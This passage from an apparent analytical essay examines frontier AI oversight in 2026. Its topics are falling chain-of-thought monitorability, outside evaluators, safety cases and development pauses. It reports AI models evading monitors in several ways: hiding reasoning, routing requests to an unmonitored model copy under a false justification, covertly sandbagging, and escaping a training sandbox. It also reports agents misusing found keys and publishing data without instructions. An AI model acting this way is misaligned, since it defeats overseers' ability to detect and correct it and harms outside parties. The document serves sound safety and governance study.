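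*Monitoring Monitorability* explains that OpenAI scores this by multiplying the share of bad cases that a monitor flags by the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 90% of bad cases and leaves alone 80% of innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it leaves no innocent cases alone.

By this measure GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. The main cause was that it wrote less, and sometimes nothing at all. Other tests in OpenAI's system card show larger changes:

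| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| How often it follows instructions about the form of its reasoning (for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Deliberate wrong answers caught by a monitor that reads only the reasoning, when the model is told to avoid detection | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
| Difficulty of mathematics it can do without writing anything down, in human working time | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

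The first row matters because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to leave things out of it. In one test, OpenAI told Astra not to think about a trivia question while answering it. Astra filled its reasoning with descriptions of sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and still answered correctly.

The UK AI Security Institute had limited time to make the measurements in the last row, and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, so the tenfold jump could be an overestimate. The institute also couldn't complete its tests of how well monitors work on Astra as an agent, so there are no published results from those tests to compare with the jump.

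Other results are more reassuring. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve hard mathematics problems while it worked on software. OpenAI chose problems that Astra couldn't solve without writing out its reasoning, and a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra can't yet hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. In most of these tests, OpenAI had to instruct Astra to misbehave. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra broke safety and security rules less often than Sol.

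But a monitor that also watches actions can still miss misbehavior. In one sabotage test, Astra sent requests to a copy of a model outside the monitoring system and presented this as a permitted experiment. A monitor with access to both Astra's reasoning and its actions let it through. When either model deliberately gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge, the first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring flagged almost none of them. If Astra tried to underperform covertly, OpenAI writes, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This affects every test of dangerous abilities, since a low score may no longer mean the model lacks the ability.

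*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a LessWrong post about the system card, also disputes the reassuring conclusion about hidden reasoning. A model could use its written reasoning for the innocent parts of a harmful plan and work out the rest without writing it down. The mathematics test doesn't rule this out, because the monitor knew to look for irrelevant mathematics. The objection seems right, and it gets stronger as models can do more without written reasoning.

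It is unclear why monitoring got so much worse in one generation. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and that further training made them worse. Astra's control instead increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture aren't the cause. It has found that control rises with the ability to work without written reasoning.

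The LessWrong post argues that greater ability can't explain the whole drop, because the drop is too large to fit the earlier trend. It suggests two other causes. Newer training data may contain many discussions of how AI companies read their models' reasoning. Astra also uses a little recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model think more internally before it writes the next word. OpenAI believes the damage from this has been minimal so far.

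Mistakes in training are another possible cause of such damage. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* mentions that Anthropic accidentally trained on its models' written reasoning, and suggests that this may be why earlier Claude models could control their reasoning much more than OpenAI's models could. OpenAI also discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some earlier models, but concluded that this had probably done little harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

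In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expects the decline to continue. A model's reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at managing their own reasoning, and improved pretraining makes them smarter before they write anything. He hopes researchers can partly reverse the decline, perhaps by combining written reasoning with monitors that read activations.

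Lindsey reports the same trend at Anthropic, where Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey gives this as one reason why monitoring activations has become urgent. In 2025 Nanda could recommend chain-of-thought monitoring as the easier option. One researcher replied that it would probably fail on the models that most needed controlling, because they would reason in ways that people couldn't read. Models haven't reached that point, but they have moved toward it.

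### Why developers go ahead without a gate

No developer has an interpretability gate, mainly because the science is immature. Even if every rival stopped work tomorrow, Anthropic wouldn't know how often its tools miss a hidden goal. Nanda's team changed course because it couldn't see a path to deep and reliable understanding.

An unhurried developer might not solve it by waiting, either. Pachocki thinks researchers probably won't soon develop a satisfactory theory of how models generalise without help from more powerful AI. Nanda also allows that large numbers of AI researchers might make breakthroughs he can't foresee. If they are right, a developer that stopped too early might wait a long time and make very little progress. But it could first use the models it already has to work on the problem, since they are much better at research than anything available in 2025.

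Developers could also do a lot with present tools. They could plant many different flaws in copies of each new model, including some that form slowly over a long training run, and publish how many their auditors find. That would give a detection rate for planted flaws in the model they are about to release, which is much better than a rate from an old one. Before training starts, they could also set a minimum score for monitoring. OpenAI measured the drop in Astra's monitorability and released the model while still investigating the cause, though waiting for the answer would not have required a mature science.

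Race pressure probably explains much of the decision to go ahead. In 2025 Amodei called it "basically unacceptable" for people to know nothing about how extremely powerful AI systems work. He proposed that democratic countries build up a lead of a year or two over China and spend part of it on interpretability. He expected any slowdown to become essentially impossible if the two sides drew level. The argument applies in much the same way to companies. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and OpenAI released its next frontier model ten weeks later.

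The race may also affect how much work goes into interpretability. Amodei complained that it gets less attention than the constant stream of new models, and urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to put more resources into it. Anthropic's move towards work that produces useful results within 18 months is partly a response to models that are already misbehaving. A developer with 14 months between models could more easily do both urgent investigations and long-term research. Still, Nanda's team gave up its larger ambition mainly because the work wasn't succeeding, and Anthropic may have had similar doubts.

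Competition can also encourage interpretability research. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to make money from interpretability in industries where customers will pay for an explanation of a model's decisions, and he told competitors who disliked the idea to invest more themselves. This commercial incentive should produce tools that explain why a model rejected a mortgage application. It gives companies less reason to pay for a detector of hidden goals, because the detector's most valuable result would be a reason not to release the product.

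## Review by people outside the company

When a developer finds a reason not to release a model, the people who weigh it usually want the release to go ahead. Even honest staff who have worked on a model for a year may well read an ambiguous result generously. The unhurried calendar therefore sets aside three months for independent experts to try to find flaws in the safety case before the developer decides whether to release the model.

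Outside reviewers rarely get the conditions they need to do this well. They need training records and conversations with staff as well as the model itself. For example, nobody could have learned from testing a finished OpenAI model that agents had been leaving one another notes during training since May. Reviewers also need to finish while the developer can still change its plans. They must be free to publish unfavourable findings, and their income shouldn't depend on what they conclude. Somebody with the power to delay the model then has to read their findings and be willing to act on them.

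The traditional arrangement, a short test just before launch, meets few of these conditions. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4. But METR said it had relatively little time to test o3 and o4-mini in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR added that testing capabilities before release isn't enough to manage the risk.

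### The bank examiner comparison

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September would check that a developer keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and assess its training methods as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

In the United States, federal examiners have a legal right to look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The law requires a full on-site examination of a large bank at least once a year, and anyone who corruptly obstructs one can go to prison for up to five years. If examiners find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its executives. National banks pay for the examinations through compulsory fees but can't choose their examiners. A senior examiner who leaves the agency must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined.

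AI evaluators have none of these powers. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, mainly because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The point about authority is clearly right, since Anthropic invited METR in and could ask it to leave, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

Bank examiners' reports on individual banks are also confidential, but this matters less because the regulator can act on evidence the public never sees. METR can't order anyone to do anything, so its influence comes almost entirely from what it publishes and what it can persuade Anthropic's staff to do. Redactions can therefore take away much of an AI evaluator's influence, though they would hardly affect a bank regulator's.

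Legal powers are not enough either. Roughly 110 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012, but they failed to stop trades that lost the bank about $6 billion. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. They had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions.

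According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the purpose of outside review is to let evaluators see safety-relevant material that the company can't publish and tell the public what they conclude from it. Some of this material would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators who have expertise, hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it.

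METR is fairly independent of AI companies financially. It has traditionally refused payment from them for its evaluations, though it accepts free computing credits, and METR's *Updates* reports that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It could manage financially without Anthropic's goodwill, but it would also lose the access it needs to do its most important work.

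Anthropic's other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. Since December 2025, Accenture has also had a joint business group with Anthropic that sells services built on Claude. Accenture's evaluations can still have value, but the partnership is hard to reconcile with the standard of independence Anthropic describes.

Gyges's complaint about closeness concerns social ties rather than money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. These ties are a real weakness, but a rule strict enough to remove them all might also exclude most of the people who know how to do the work.

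OpenAI has so far done less, though Sam Altman pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms don't fulfil the pledge, because each group can access only what its agreed task requires.

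The tasks are worthwhile. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can choose its own priorities within that run. Apollo will send a team of six for four months to investigate whether training gave models a reason to subvert their safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to assess a company that might buy it.

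OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Under the terms in its announcement, OpenAI can also request delays in publication.

A more unusual rule bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule reasonably stops an evaluator from publishing a careless remark as fact. But if an evaluator asked the on-call staff why they let the Hugging Face test continue on 27 June, their answer might not be written down anywhere, and OpenAI could keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it.

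| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to be there | The law | Anthropic's invitation | A four-month agreement |
| Access | All the bank's affairs | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, records and researchers |
| Publication | Reports on individual banks stay confidential | No company veto; narrow redactions | Redactions and delays on request; limits on using staff interviews |
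| Who can act on a bad finding | The regulator | Anthropic | OpenAI |

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after it signed the agreements, so these assessments could not have influenced the release. Apollo's assessment lasts four months, one month longer than in the unhurried calendar, but OpenAI has not promised to wait for the results. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release another frontier model before Apollo finished.

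### What other developers and governments allow

Google and Meta have allowed outside review at least once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, they joined Anthropic and OpenAI in giving METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which of its confidential information could appear in the public report.

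This exercise improved on an ordinary pre-release test in one way. METR examined companies and not just individual products, so internal models counted even if nobody planned to sell them. METR designed the exercise to be repeated, but occasional visits are still different from working inside the company. xAI was not among the four participants, and xAI, Google and Meta don't seem to have announced an arrangement like Anthropic's.

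xAI has agreed to let the US government test its models. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for access to new models before release. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) describes this as a policy shift and gives the immediate cause as Anthropic's Mythos, whose skill at finding software flaws had alarmed officials. US news outlets also reported that the National Security Agency was testing Mythos.

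Government testers don't need a developer's money or approval to survive, and they can compare a model's abilities with classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. But early access to a model doesn't by itself give them access to training logs or staff. The UK AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final version of GPT-5.5, and it too depends on developers' cooperation.

### Anthropic's rules for reviewing risk reports

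Anthropic has had written rules on outside review since before METR's staff moved in. They cover its periodic risk reports and not each new model. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when two things are true of a report:

- It covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.
- The public version is so heavily redacted that readers couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with it.

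Anthropic's leaders, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the redactions are that heavy. The trust can also request a review. The rule could soon apply, because Anthropic has already declared the research threshold met, based on models it expects to build.

The terms of a full review are good. Reviewers get the whole report except for anything Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They assess the evidence and reasoning, recommend ways to reduce the risk and judge whether the public redactions are reasonable. They can't disclose confidential information but may otherwise publish freely, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

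The rules on conflicts of interest also address part of Gyges's objection. The reviewers, and everyone above them in their organisation, may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a relative, partner or housemate who works there. This is close to the accountant's standard, though it doesn't cover friendship. METR less clearly meets another rule, that reviewers shouldn't be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.

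The timing of outside review is much weaker. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk report and make the decisions that follow from it, then send the report to the board and the trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The review can therefore appear 37 days after the board gets the report, and the board doesn't have to wait for it.

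Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for feedback on a draft, and it hopes eventually to have the full review finished before the board does its own. It calls the practice an experiment. For now, reviewers mostly judge a decision the company has already made, whereas in the unhurried process their objections could still stop the model.

### What reviewers have found so far

METR's review of the February 2026 risk report shows why the effort is worthwhile. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey had too few respondents, and questions too coarse, to reveal much about the overall risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

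METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on Anthropic's report alone. The later evidence was reassuring by May, but nobody could have used it to justify the release.

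The review led Anthropic to plan changes to the report, and METR wrote a second version of the review to cover them. One of METR's criticisms turned out to be important. METR warned that Anthropic was looking for full automation of AI research and had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before then.

By August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic was reporting that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's report on this speed-up, with access to a private version of the report and a great deal of other internal data. It agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

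An embedded evaluator should be able to make this kind of disagreement public. The disagreement also suggests that METR's ties to Anthropic don't stop it from publicly contradicting the company, at least when the stakes are moderate. But METR published on 5 November, 113 days after the date to which its judgement applied. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 during that time and Fable 5.2 four days after METR published.

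Another METR team reviewed a different section of the same risk report on much weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers' conclusions did not change.

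By contrast, when METR had much deeper access for its separate study of how fast Anthropic was progressing, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Counting redactions would make the shallower review look more open, because a company has little to remove when reviewers see little that is secret.

METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the undisclosed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on a question that even people who saw all the evidence found hard to answer confidently.

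Ajeya Cotra of METR had warned about this problem six weeks earlier in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that talk of "auditing" AI developers is premature because auditors need precise claims to check, and companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring the risk. Cotra wants investigators to work more like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that others can judge both the company and the investigators.

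Cotra considered METR's report on the Hugging Face attack a fairly good example, and thought a careful reader could interpret it about as well as its authors. Nobody could say the same of the November study. The two probably differ because details of why research has sped up might help a rival train a better model, while details of an embarrassing attack would not.

Short spells inside a company have also been useful. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, and another METR employee later worked with someone from Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring systems. In both cases, they found new vulnerabilities.

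### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general. The accord is two pages long, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control it asks for:

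1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

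The fourth layer addresses a weakness in the other arrangements by sending an evaluator's findings to people who can overrule the chief executive. However, these people sit on the company's own board, and they don't have to hold back a model until the evaluator is satisfied.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

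They will need those standards, because the accord leaves open who may act as an evaluator and what makes one independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might give a team full access to the company, while the other might hire a firm to check a few controls that the firm helped design. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the argument holds up. OpenAI presents its four limited agreements as fulfilling the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible, though he considers the agreements well short of what Altman promised.

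### How much rivals explain

Rivalry is the best explanation for the redactions. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers, and it let METR question its August report in public, so it doesn't seem to have been hiding bad news. It would have had much less reason to redact if its rivals had stopped work. In December it published its loss curve after OpenAI had published its own, which suggests that companies will disclose more if their competitors do. Even a company without rivals would have to protect details that could help someone build a weapon or steal a model.

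Evaluators can also leak those details. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May tried to reach internal data through a part of its system that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An organisation that holds secrets from several frontier developers is an attractive target. The risk is lower when evaluators work on the developer's equipment, and an unhurried developer would probably insist on this.

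Competition is a less convincing excuse for finishing the review after the decision. Anthropic's outside reviewers need about 37 days after the board receives a report. A company that could put off pretraining for six weeks could presumably have waited for the review. The more likely reasons are that the practice is new and that nobody has made the company wait.

The differences between Anthropic and OpenAI also suggest that the race doesn't explain everything. The two companies face about the same competitive pressure, yet Anthropic gives METR general access, while OpenAI limits each evaluator to a particular task and restricts the use of staff interviews. OpenAI's leaders could adopt Anthropic's terms now.

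Reviewers would still be scarce if the race ended. METR has six people at Anthropic and two projects planned at OpenAI, and it wrote the joint study of four developers. If METR overlooks a kind of problem, several companies probably overlook it too. Donors can pay for more staff, but few people understand frontier training well enough to find what its developers have missed, and many of them already work for the developers. Rivalry makes this somewhat worse by raising what companies will pay them. Standards would also still be lacking after the race, for the scientific reasons Cotra gives.

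Most organisations dislike having outsiders read their messages and publish their mistakes, and a monopoly would have even less reason to accept it. Competition has helped here. Altman promised embedded evaluators because Anthropic had done so, which fits Amodei's idea of a race to the top. But OpenAI then signed weaker terms, and no evaluator could hold it to the promise. In his November essay, Amodei asks for a law that would put embedded evaluators in every frontier developer. If the law gave them a right of entry like a bank examiner's, they could criticise a company without risking their access to it.

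## Deciding whether to release, hold back or stop

Even an evaluator with a right of entry can only report what it finds. Someone else has to decide whether the model goes to customers, stays inside the company or gets no further training. Keeping a model inside the company is a much weaker precaution than stopping work on it, because an unreleased model can still do harm. For example, OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

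An unhurried developer would write a safety case before each of these decisions and have a separate team write the best refutation it could. Someone who gains nothing from the release, such as a regulator or a board committee whose members own no shares in the company, would then read both and decide. These decision-makers might be too cautious, since the public blames officials more readily for accidents than for delays, so they would have to give written reasons for refusing as well as for approving.

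### A small safety case

Suppose a developer wants to give a new coding agent to selected customers for 100 days, and expects them to set it 10 million tasks. It claims that the agent won't cause a serious cyberattack on its own initiative during that time. The argument runs as follows:

1. In 300,000 realistic test tasks, the agent never tried to attack anything. The true rate is therefore probably below 1 in 100,000, which allows for at most 100 attempts during the trial.
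2. A monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions. It blocked 99% of the attacks that staff planted to test it, so about one of the 100 attempts would get through.
3. Staff can shut the agent down for every customer within minutes and have practised doing so. They would probably stop that one attack before it did serious harm.

The weakest premise is that the monitor would block 99% of real attacks. Staff planted the attacks in the test, but the agent would choose its own and might attack mainly when it expected the monitor to miss it. Detection rates can also drop sharply from one model to the next, as OpenAI found when a monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of GPT-6 Astra's deliberate wrong answers. If the monitor in the example did that badly, about 89 of the 100 attempts would get through. It should do better because it also sees actions, but staff would have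 to test it on the new agent to find out how much better.

The team writing the refutation should therefore have the new agent plan the attacks and instruct it to evade the monitor. If the monitor then blocked only 90% of attempts, ten would get through, and the developer would need a better monitor or a smaller trial. The team should also challenge the first premise, since the agent might have behaved well on the 300,000 tasks only because it recognised them as tests.

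All the premises could also fail together, because an older model may have written the test tasks, graded the results and helped to build the monitor. Anthropic's policy recommends that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers should consider whether those systems have manipulated the key evidence. If developers suspected this, they could trust few of the numbers in this safety case unless people had checked a good sample of the work themselves.

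### Widening access and taking it back

A trial with a few users also limits how much can go wrong if the safety case is mistaken. If staff give an agent *N* tasks without a serious incident, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*N*. If customers then give it *M* tasks, the expected number of incidents could still be as high as

3 × *M*/*N*.

After a million tasks inside the company without an incident, a trial of two million could produce up to six incidents. Going straight to a public release with 100 million tasks could produce up to 300. These figures assume that customers use the agent as staff do. Because customers will use it differently, the developer should widen access more slowly than the formula suggests.

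A developer also needs a reliable way to withdraw a model after release. In April 2025, OpenAI had to start withdrawing an update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it, because the model agreed with users so readily that it encouraged their bad ideas. By OpenAI's own account, some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but the company's measurements looked good and users in a small trial liked the update. OpenAI later admitted that releasing it was the wrong decision, and has since said that it will treat this sort of concern about behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

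Withdrawal worked because OpenAI ran the model on its own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them. Stopping a model inside the company can also fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the filter on internet addresses, and that OpenAI's kill switch didn't work. By November the company said that a stop order would halt a research model within 35 seconds. An unhurried developer would have tested the switch before needing it, and would keep testing it on each new model.

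### Who decides now

None of the three best-documented developers leaves the ordinary decision to somebody without a stake in the company.

| Developer | Who makes the decision | Who else can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role |
| OpenAI | The company's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
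| Google DeepMind | Internal councils that review the safety case | Google's management |

Anthropic comes fairly close to having a written refutation. Staff review a draft risk report for weak methods and missing evidence, and their criticisms go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer with the report. At least 200 employees must see the unredacted final version. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. But the critics work for the people who decide, and the yearly outside review that Anthropic commissions covers whether it followed its own procedures, not whether its decisions were good.

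The board and the trust get a binding vote when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk. A vote makes sense here because "others are doing it anyway" is the easiest argument for a company to abuse. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they are about as close to the unhurried decision-maker as any developer has. However, the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the case depends heavily on marginal risk, so the trust may never vote if the chief executive thinks it doesn't.

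OpenAI's board committee has broader formal powers. Since September 2024, it has been able to delay a release until the company addresses the committee's safety concerns. Its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether the committee had ever held back a release, so outsiders can't tell how much this power matters in practice.

Google DeepMind's framework most resembles a formal gate. If a model has reached one of the framework's critical thresholds, Google can't make it generally available until the appropriate internal governance body has judged the safety case adequate.

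In its policy, Anthropic says it expects developers to disagree about what counts as a good argument for safety, and concludes that it would probably be best for third parties to judge which arguments are adequate. Nobody has set up such a system yet, so Anthropic judges its own arguments.

### When developers have waited

Developers have sometimes held a model back or stopped work on it, and have usually given their reasons. The best-known cases are below.

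| What the developer delayed | How long | Competition | Main use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: full release of GPT-2 (2019) | Almost 9 months | Weak | Studying misuse |
| Anthropic: release of the first Claude (2022) | Up to a year | Moderate | Safety research |
| Anthropic: public release of a model like Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | About 2 months | Strong | Repairing other organisations' software |
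| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning (summer 2026) | 2 weeks | Strong | Security and monitoring |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models (September 2026) | 4 weeks | Strong | Rebuilding the training environment |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model (November 2026) | At least 6 weeks | Strong | Security and alignment |

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released three larger versions over the following months, the last of which was the full model, in November. During that time, it worked with outside researchers to study how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. In one study, people rated the credibility of text from the full model at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version. A staged release should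 provide measurements like this of how much difference the next step would make. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

OpenAI lost little by waiting to release the full version of GPT-2, since it had no product to sell. By August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University had built their own version with about $50,000 worth of computing, so OpenAI couldn't have kept the model's abilities from others for much longer.

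Anthropic gave up more in 2022. It trained the first version of Claude that spring and, according to its March 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Claude followed in March 2023. Anthropic explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, so it expected a release to speed up the field less. It may well have passed up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot. Still, it had almost no customers to disappoint, and it reasoned from marginal risk when it ended the wait because others had caught up.

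By April 2026 both companies had a lot to lose. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model to about a dozen large partners and some 40 other organisations that maintain important software, with up to $100 million in free use, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so its own rules didn't require this. By June the company was offering Fable 5 to the public with filters on cybersecurity. Two months is a short time to repair much of the world's software, but the partners got a head start that an ordinary launch wouldn't have given them.

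OpenAI's slowdown on Astra in August may have been the first time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI said at the time that it would eventually release the model, so it had in effect decided to go ahead and was working out when, although much of the safety work was unfinished. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might make such a pause necessary. By early September, however, Anthropic had also paused some training.

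### The September pause

In mid-September, Altman argued that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast his company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Ten days later, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed several incidents from the summer. In one, agents found developer keys and used them to collect public data from the Department of Education. In another, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without instructions to do so.

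The immediate cause of the pause was the escape on 20 September, which Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) traces to a configuration error. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and expected to pause again as new problems emerged. This condition for restarting is real but vague, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had been met.

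OpenAI used the pause to build an "offline world" for training and have its strongest models attack it, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October. The attacking agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Agents had used the last two kinds of weakness in July. OpenAI had spent its earlier two-week pause hardening its research environments, so the later findings suggest that it had restarted too soon. With stronger defences in place, OpenAI resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

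Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that this September pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position. They added that the company increasingly has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers keep to the same standards. 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the passage.

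They don't seem to have estimated how much the pause set OpenAI back, and the effect is hard to see in the company's releases. OpenAI published an update to two smaller GPT-6 models on 7 October, in the middle of the pause. It released another model three days after the pause ended, and GPT-6.2 Astra 25 days after it ended. The pause may still delay later models. Some of the burden also continues after a pause, since OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it watches.

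### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei announced Anthropic's delay a few hours earlier the same day. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. Amodei also notes that these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

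The six-week delay gave Anthropic time to improve the next model's alignment and better protect its weights. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to safety projects. The reassignment may matter more than the delay, because the people who make models more capable are scarce and can't do both jobs at once.

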